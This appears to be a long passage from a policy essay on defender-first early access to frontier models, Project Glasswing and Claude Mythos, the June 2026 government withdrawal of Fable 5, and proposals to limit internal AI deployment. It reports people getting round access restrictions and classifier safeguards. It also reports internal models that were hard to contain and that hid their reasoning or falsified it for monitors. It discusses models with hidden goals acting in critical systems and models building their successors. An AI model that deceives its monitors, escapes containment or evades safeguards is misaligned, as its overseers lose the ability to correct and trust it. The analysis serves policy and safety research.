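| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| 2 years | 72% | 11% |
| No end | 72% | 11% |

Fast defenders need about five months on average, and slow attackers need about a year. A 63-day window is usually too short here. In 55% of cases neither side has finished by the public release, so a longer window helps a great deal.

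Slow defenders need two years on average, while fast attackers need three months. By the end of the first year, the attackers have won in 88% of cases, and a second year adds about 0.1 percentage points to the defenders' chance of success. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise their chance of success within a year from 11% to 20%. A developer whose partners are slow should therefore pay for engineers to help them before it extends the early-access period.

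The formula leaves out the possibility that a recipient leaks the model. Suppose each organisation admitted adds 0.005 a year to the attackers' rate in the fast-defender case. With a one-year window, each member of a group of 50 would have a 66% chance of success, so 33 would be protected on average. In a group of 200, the chance would fall to 56%, but 111 would be protected on average. Admitting more defenders can therefore be worthwhile even though it makes a leak more likely, unless the later recipients matter much less or a leak would do great harm to everyone outside the group.

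### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave defenders access instead. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

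IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* classifies Project Glasswing as a differential access programme. The project most resembles the rapid response group, because Anthropic chose partners whose software much of the world relies on.

Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers had repaired all of these before the announcement.

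On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then, so nearly all of those defenders did not yet have access.

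### Access that Anthropic did not grant

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group got around the access restriction on Mythos Preview the day the model was announced, apparently by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. The group gathers information about unreleased AI models on a private Discord channel, and it gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Two weeks after the launch, the group reportedly still had access but had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

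These people were apparently curious rather than hostile, but a criminal group with the same contractor and the same guess would have found a substitute immediately, which in Commey's terms means a waiting time of zero for attackers. The intruders used the model on hosted systems and are not reported to have taken its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

### How large the jump was

Giving defenders early access achieves little if the public can already buy an equivalent model. Some sceptics made this argument about Mythos Preview, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking tests and caused no catastrophe when it launched. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and considered the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

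The jump in exploitation ability was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models got nearly perfect scores. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

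The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing for this work, and OpenAI's security initiative, Daybreak, added more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Their lead developer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors.

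Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. The model can check a suspected flaw by writing an attack that exploits it, so people waste less time on flaws that aren't real.

If Epoch AI is right, withholding Mythos Preview hindered attackers more than defenders. It denied attackers a much better tool for exploiting flaws. Defenders outside the programme could still look for flaws with public models, although they had to do more checking and pay for it themselves. That supports restricting the model, but it also means some of Project Glasswing's success came from its budget and could have come earlier, with older models.

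### From finding flaws to repairing them

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it. On May 22, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the first partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

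Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic was running its own search. It had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75.

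| Date | Open-source flaws of any severity reported to maintainers | Known repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 in 281 projects | 97 | 6% |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low share of reported flaws that had been repaired. Most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, Anthropic could miss repairs that maintainers didn't announce, and the maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to send reports more slowly. The deadline has since passed for flaws reported in the spring, so it no longer explains why so few of them have been repaired.

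The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost nothing had been repaired, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has since published more details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked its public record about five months after the launch. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found that Anthropic claimed 421 repairs but listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92% as serious and the maintainers 51%. This gap weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that the model judges severity well, at least when nobody checks its ratings.

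Much of the difference between Mozilla and the open-source projects is probably because Mozilla's staff were repairing their own code. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who have to confirm reports from strangers while already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written ones. Business customers who scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A weaker model used by people who can change the code may therefore protect more software than a stronger one whose findings wait in a queue.

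### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. On June 2, a week before the release, it still wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced, but outsiders had little warning.

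Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the two share an underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When they detect one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Project Glasswing's members received Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking.

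People offered rewards for breaking Fable 5's safeguards spent over 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects complete protection to be impossible and aims to make attacks slow and expensive enough to catch.

The safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's own partners, found the bypass that led to the government's June order against both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations that the government had approved. Partners elsewhere had to wait longer, which shows that early access depends on government permission.

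In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Members of Project Glasswing moved to a level called Specialized Access. A defender-first window is supposed to end when everyone gets the model, but here the public got the model without its strongest hacking abilities, and vetted professionals kept access to those abilities with no end date.

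OpenAI, by contrast, sold GPT-5.5, a somewhat weaker model, to the public while Mythos Preview was restricted. Attackers who needed only GPT-5.5's abilities could already use that model, so Anthropic's restriction could delay only those who needed more.

### Applying the formula to Mythos

Sixty-three days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. With Commey's rates for fast defenders and slow attackers, a window of that length has a 33% chance of success. Commey chose those rates as illustrations and nobody has measured the real ones, so the 33% is not an estimate of Project Glasswing's chance of success.

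The end of the window is also uncertain. Commey's model assumes that the window closes when the weights are published, but Fable 5 runs only on hosted systems, where classifiers block most hacking requests. As long as the classifiers work, attackers gain little from the public release, and the window for the dangerous abilities stays open. In that case, it had lasted six months by October 7, and the same rates give 60% for a window of that length.

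Those rates seem too optimistic for open-source software, given the repair figures. Even if all 629 repairs known in November were of flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have repaired 39% of the 1,596 flaws in a little over five months, a rate of about 1.1 a year instead of 2.5. If attackers' rate is still 0.95, the chance of success falls to 16% for 63 days and 47% for a year.

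The true rate could be higher, since Anthropic's count misses some repairs and its May total may have included duplicates. But the calculation ignores the time needed to find and report a flaw and the time users take to install the repair. It also covers only open-source projects. Companies like Mozilla, which can repair hundreds of flaws in one release, may have a rate well above 2.5.

A flaw reported on the day of the announcement would have reached its 90-day deadline on July 6, almost four weeks after Fable 5 appeared. If Anthropic had published the weights in June, attackers would have had the model while many maintainers were still within the time the industry normally allows for fixing flaws. The classifiers therefore mattered more to these maintainers than the 63 days of early access.

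### What would show that a window worked

The number of flaws defenders find is poor evidence that early access worked. The absence of a disaster is also poor evidence, and is as hard to interpret as the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2.

Better evidence would include how long each defender took to install a repair after getting access, and when attackers first had a comparable tool. The second is harder to learn, but criminal cases and captured attack code sometimes reveal it. The most useful comparison would be between software that the programme covered and similar software that it did not. If attackers later broke into the uncovered software much more often, and through the kinds of flaws that had been repaired in the covered software, the head start probably helped. A fair comparison would have to account for Anthropic choosing the most important software first, since attackers also prefer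 important targets.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone can later use it to check that the document has not changed. If criminals later exploit a flaw, investigators will be able to tell whether Anthropic had already recorded it. An attack using a flaw that Anthropic knew about but nobody had repaired would be a clear failure of the programme.

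Others are already finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the start-up AISLE discovered and fixed well before Anthropic's report. An attacker could have found these flaws first. By Garrity's count, fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer after five months. Many of the rest may be false alarms or duplicates, but maintainers could be repairing the real ones if they knew about them.

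Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested repairs and coverage of important open-source projects, instead of to a date. This would prevent a developer from ending the early-access window before it had protected anyone. But defenders with no deadline have less reason to hurry, and attackers keep searching in the meantime. Anthropic named neither milestones nor a latest date in April, but a developer could set both, as the 90-day convention does for individual flaws, and publish them at the start.

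### Biology and loss of control

Software suits this approach unusually well, because one repair can protect every copy of a program within days of its release. The nearest equivalents against biological threats are vaccines, drugs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, most of which take far longer to develop and deploy.

Suppose that protection against a new kind of engineered virus takes five years on average, and that attackers need ten because they also have to acquire laboratory skills. A one-year head start for defenders then has a 17% chance of success, and a ten-year head start has a 63% chance. If attackers needed only one year, the chance would be at most 17% for a head start of any length. A head start of a few months is therefore nearly useless in biology, but restricting a dangerous ability for many years could be worthwhile if attackers are slow.

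In June, Anthropic planned to let a small number of life-science researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, mainly to speed up medical research. It did not suggest that the researchers would make these abilities safe for everyone else by some date. Models of this class did well, without specific training, at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus. Access to abilities that serve both purposes may have to be limited to trusted users permanently.

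The approach fits loss of control even less well. Project Glasswing gives the model to trustworthy people, which makes sense if the danger comes from whoever uses it. Their good character helps little if the model itself might act against them. Early users might notice bad behaviour, but the developer would have to correct it by further training, with uncertain results, rather than by sending out a patch.

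A defender-first window could even increase the risk of losing control of a model. It puts a new model to work on the software that runs banks, hospitals and power grids when people have the least experience with the model. A model with hidden harmful goals would be very well placed to act on them there. To reduce this risk, the first outsiders to get a model should be evaluators who test it on isolated machines, and the operators of critical systems should get it later.

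## The objection that restriction leaves power with those who keep access

Evaluators and chosen defenders may get a withheld model early, but its developer has it before any of them. The developer can use it for almost anything, and the public may not know that the model exists. Critics of restricted release argue as follows:

1. A developer that withholds a model from the public goes on using it, and a government may use it too.
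2. The model gives them an economic, military or political advantage.
3. Outsiders can neither check what they do with it nor counter it.

Withholding a model from release while some people continue to use it concentrates power in those people. Vetting who gets access does not help, because the danger comes from people who would pass the vetting.

### From internal use to control

Anyone who seizes power normally needs many people to help. Soldiers and officials have to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or talk to the press. A small group with exclusive use of very capable AI could replace much of that help with copies of a model. Today's models are probably too weak for this, so the argument is mainly about the later models that companies will use them to build.

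*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, describes a scenario in which a company lets a model do AI research internally, and the model builds a stronger successor. If the successor can take over and has goals that lead it to, it does so after the company releases it. Otherwise the company puts it to work on the next model, and the cycle repeats. By the time anyone tests a dangerous model for release, its predecessors have already shaped its goals. Those goals might be ones that no human holds, or those of one person or a small group.

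If this is right, a safety test before release comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main risk is to the customer, whereas AI can do harm before it leaves the company.

Protections inside companies can also be weaker than the ones customers get. OpenAI had turned off its hacking filters for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". These failures to control a model do not show that anyone at a company is seeking power, but a company that cannot see what its agents are doing may also fail to notice how a few employees are using them.

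*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI does much of their research. Developers would have to keep understanding the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested. They would also need tools to detect internal AI agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission. The same tools could expose employees who secretly trained a model to serve only themselves, if someone outside the group could see the results.

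*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that the law should cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. European law may already do so. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the EU's AI Act excludes models they never release.

### A gap of about five points

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post of November 24, 2026, Brinton estimates how far insiders are ahead. He used a chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic, which shows the company's released and unreleased models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from late February to late September, he compared the models available inside Anthropic with those available to the public. The average gap was about five points.

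On the same index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points higher than its predecessor, so five points is a bit less than the gain from one good upgrade. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months, on its own index in 2026. If a point meant the same on both indexes, five points would have put Anthropic's staff about two and a half months ahead of the public.

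Brinton gets 5.4 points if he includes the period in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. The withdrawal lasted 18 days out of about seven months, so for it to add 0.4 points to the average, the gap must have been very roughly five points wider on those days. Withdrawing one model from the public may have doubled the gap during that time.

The calculation covers one company over seven months. Anthropic was holding back its Mythos models for more than three of those months, so the average gap may be larger than usual. But METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a small team may have had it earlier. An average score can also hide a large lead in one field. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

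A lead of a few months matters more if the people who have it can use it to go faster. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

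If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, it adds about 0.8 years of progress at the old pace each year. But competitors use AI too, so only part of this gain comes from models they lack. If the best public models gave a competitor 0.6 of those 0.8 years, the unreleased ones would add the remaining 0.2, or about ten weeks of progress for every year of restriction. Nobody has measured this split. An advantage of that size would help a company against its rivals but would not let it dominate a country.

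### Whether the gap will grow

In November, citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for human monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and the report gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are.

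If the companies stop releasing their best models but keep using them, the gap between them and everyone else will widen every month. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model is harmless until somebody sells it, but it doesn't answer the objection about power, because a perfectly safe and obedient internal model would give its owner an even more reliable advantage.

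In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow even without such fears. He points out that a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research, such as building classifiers, designing products and dealing with lawyers. If new models begin to replace office workers, each release might also provoke the public or the government. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first may also care less about selling its current model.

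As research speeds up, a gap of the same length also covers more progress. If the pace doubles, the company makes as much progress internally in three months as it used to make in six.

Anthropic's own behaviour is some evidence against this forecast. It released Fable 5 fifteen weeks after it began using the first Mythos model internally, and it had doubled its safeguards staff to do so. Companies still need revenue from customers to pay for computing power, which gives them a reason to release models. That reason will weaken if investors become willing to fund research without sales.

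### Using only released models for research

Brinton proposes a simple rule under which laboratories could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He does not think it would be enough by itself to control the pace of AI. But he considers it clear, and thinks it would let companies keep their revenue and let the United States stay ahead of China.

Amodei proposed that a company should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel wants a stricter rule that would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that time.

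*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests limiting developers' own use of new models. A developer would send an auditor a hash of a new model's weights, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90.

The first Mythos model shows how much these rules differ. Anthropic began using it internally on February 24, 2026, and the public got Fable 5 on June 9. If Anthropic had filed a hash on the first day, released Fable 5 on the same date, and not had to withdraw it, the model could have begun helping with research on these dates:

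| Rule | Earliest use for AI research |
|---|---|
| No rule | February 24 |
| Ten days of safety testing | March 6 |
| 90 days of safety testing | May 25 |
| Public release first (Brinton) | June 9 |
| Public release and 90 days of use (Patel) | September 7 |

Brinton's rule would stop a company from building several generations of models in secret, each with the help of the last. Outsiders would see what a model could do before the company used it to build the next one, and users would find faults that the company's testers had missed.

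The rule would not limit other kinds of power. A company could still use an unreleased model to trade shares or plan its lobbying, because neither is research and development. The public version might also lack the abilities that matter most. Fable 5 blocks most hacking requests, yet Patel would treat its release as enough for Anthropic to use Mythos in its research. He even thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use them to catch up.

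The rule could push companies to release unsafe models. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from using a new model for research. Releasing the model before its safeguards are ready would lose the company 4 units through lawsuits and damaged trust, and would do 20 units of harm to the public. Without the rule, the company would use the model internally and hold back the release. With the rule, it would gain 6 units overall by releasing the model at once, and the public would lose 20.

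Patel says companies should take the time to build safeguards, but his rule gives them a reason to hurry. A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic still wrote that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. Under either Brinton's or Patel's rule, it would have had a strong incentive to conclude in March that its safeguards were strong enough. It might also have moved people to work on safeguards in February instead of May, which would have been a benefit. To get that benefit without the danger, someone outside the company would have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. If they decided it wasn't, the company could neither release the model nor use it for research.

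Patel responds to the worry about unsafe releases by arguing that a model too dangerous for the public must be even more dangerous when it builds its successor. In his view, the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with research. He is right about misalignment, because a company should not put a model that deceives its monitors in charge of training the next one.

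It is wrong about misuse. A model that obediently helped anyone design a virus would be far too dangerous to offer to hundreds of millions of strangers, but 200 vetted researchers might use it safely. Brinton's rule would forbid the researchers' fairly safe use because public use was unsafe. People who want AI research to slow down may accept this, but they should not defend it by claiming that the two risks are the same.

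*Beware delaying public deployment* also favours releasing models before using them for AI research, at least once the models can nearly automate that research. The essay concedes that delaying a release probably helps prevent misuse in the near term, but finds the effect over the next one to five years unclear. It says the biggest drawback of releasing may be that it helps other developers, who can use the model for research or copy it. A testing period before internal use avoids that drawback and creates no pressure to release, but it doesn't let the public see what the company has built.

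### The withdrawal of Fable 5

If companies should not decide these matters alone, governments are the obvious alternative. The US government provided an early example of how that might work in June 2026, when it controlled access to two companies' newest models.

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

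Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times (2026), wrote that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible, since Lutnick named a kind of risk and Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details.

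The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. According to the firm, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and had advised companies for years that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. Even if the fear about China and Russia was reasonable, the firm found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to restrict all foreigners.

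Outsiders had little chance to judge the decision. Just Security, a legal website, noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to the department asking for its legal authority and the facts behind its finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued.

Technical evidence Anthropic later published makes the order look excessive. Amazon's researchers had reported a bypass that, in one case, got Fable 5 to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic chose these tests, but the government's own researchers also thought highly of the safeguards.

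On June 26 Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days.

The dispute left the government with more access than before. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to its most important new models, assign staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and early testing by a capable agency could make releases safer. But officials also gained an earlier look at the models, and the dispute had shown that officials could switch them off. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, had reasons to appease the administration well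 beyond its federal contracts.

Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". By that standard, the main problem in June was that one government official could stop a release without publishing a reason.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the rules for Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report by The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI expected this limited release to last a couple of weeks.

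OpenAI's public statement, which McNeal quotes, is milder. In it, OpenAI says that the government asked for a limited preview and that the company had shared the list of participants with it. That could mean only that officials knew who was taking part. The statement does not settle whether they also had to approve each customer, which would give them a veto and matter a great deal to anyone worried about power.

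The process was formally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing may have seemed risky. The company wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release.

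Both cases show how quickly a safety measure can let a government decide which companies may use the best AI. Neither shows officials using a model to gain power for themselves, but a government that wanted to reward its friends could use the same procedure and give the same reasons.

### Those left outside

The June order applied equally to allies and adversaries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair critical software regained access later than the major American firms and government agencies that Reddie (2026) describes.

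A country that depends on a model hosted in the United States can therefore lose access to it in an evening. It can turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off, and Kimi K2.7 did as well as Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. As long as such models are only a few months behind the best American ones, cutting a country off gives the United States limited power over it. If American companies start keeping their best models to themselves, that gap may widen, partly because foreign developers would have less to copy.

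Small firms may also have to wait longer for access. When officials or developers approve applicants one at a time, well-known companies with staff in Washington are likely to come first, and a start-up may not know whom to ask. If a competitor gets a much better model two months earlier, the start-up could permanently lose customers, even if it is eventually approved.

Independent researchers lose the ability to check what companies claim. Lorica notes that even METR, which worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models. Developers could give more outside researchers early access, but *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this would miss much of the value of a public release, because wide use reveals what a model can do. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to help with frontier AI research. That would hinder outside safety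 researchers too, since much of their work looks the same as the work he wants to block. They would need an exemption, and someone would have to decide who got one.

### Whether stopping internal use solves the problem

People who favour waiting can accept nearly all of this and reply that the objection counts only against withholding release while training and internal use continue. *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise tentatively advises against delaying public release unless developers also slow down development and internal use. Nobody can gain power from a model that has not been trained. A company that trains one but may use it only for safety tests has a much smaller advantage, although its executives would still control a powerful system and might be tempted to break the rule.

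The reply is sound, and it turns the objection into an argument for stopping earlier. But somebody has to enforce the halt, and making sure that everybody slows down creates pressure to centralise power. Carlsmith points out that a company that slows down by itself does not centralise power much, since it needs no authority over anyone else.

Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country. Governments already regulate aircraft and nuclear power, and he considers it reasonable to make AI companies satisfy a neutral third party before they proceed. It is harder between countries because no world government exists to enforce such rules. He doubts that creating one would clearly be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI, because a body with a worldwide monopoly on force would itself be dangerous.

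Waiting is meant to make AI safer, but alignment researchers may need powerful models for that work. A halt that exempts them gives some people access that everyone else lacks, which is the inequality the objection is about. A complete halt avoids this inequality but also stops much of the research that was supposed to justify the wait. Carlsmith thinks restraint that allows safety research to continue is probably better, but recognises that it tends to centralise AI development more.

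How much power an enforcer gains depends largely on what it needs to do its job. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor receives a hash, which it can later use to check whether a company used a different model from the one it registered, but can't use to run either model. A regulator could also inspect records of computing use, or order a company to stop a training run, without having the model. Finding a secret data centre in another country would require far more intrusive powers.

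In the June cases, by contrast, the government that restricted the models also secured early access to future ones. Some access is hard to avoid, because officials who never test a model have to rely on its developer's word. A law could limit that access by letting the regulator's testers use a model only for evaluation and barring them from passing it to the army or the intelligence agencies. It could also let companies and customers challenge decisions in court. The regulator could still make mistakes or favour particular companies, but it would have no powerful AI of its own to use against the public.

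## Waiting by agreement

If every developer stopped at the same point, none would fall behind the others. Several proposals are meant to bring this about, ranging from inspectors inside American companies to a worldwide halt. They differ in whom they would bind and at what stage, and few bind anyone yet.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

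A company has little reason to hold back a model if it cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Evaluators make competitors' promises believable. The later steps could delay training and use, but in November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei set out what he would like American law to require of frontier companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe five principles:

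1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test each model. The government can block commercial releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic has promised voluntarily becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
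4. **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block training is the largest change, since in June Amodei had asked only for a power to block deployment.

The power's usefulness depends on when officials could use it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than a billion dollars of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The November essay's "unacceptable risk" sounds like a lower threshold, but Congress would have to define the term.

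### The speed limit

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in modest ways for years, for example by having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme form, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

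Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits would add little delay. Suppose six more generations of Claude lead to a model that Anthropic can no longer stop. If research ceases during each wait, the six waits add 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose only seven days of progress in a 14-day wait.

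| Wait for each model | Total delay if research stops | Total delay if research continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

The legal version might therefore gain six to 18 months. The upper end of that range overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, while Anthropic's own version would gain far less than a year.

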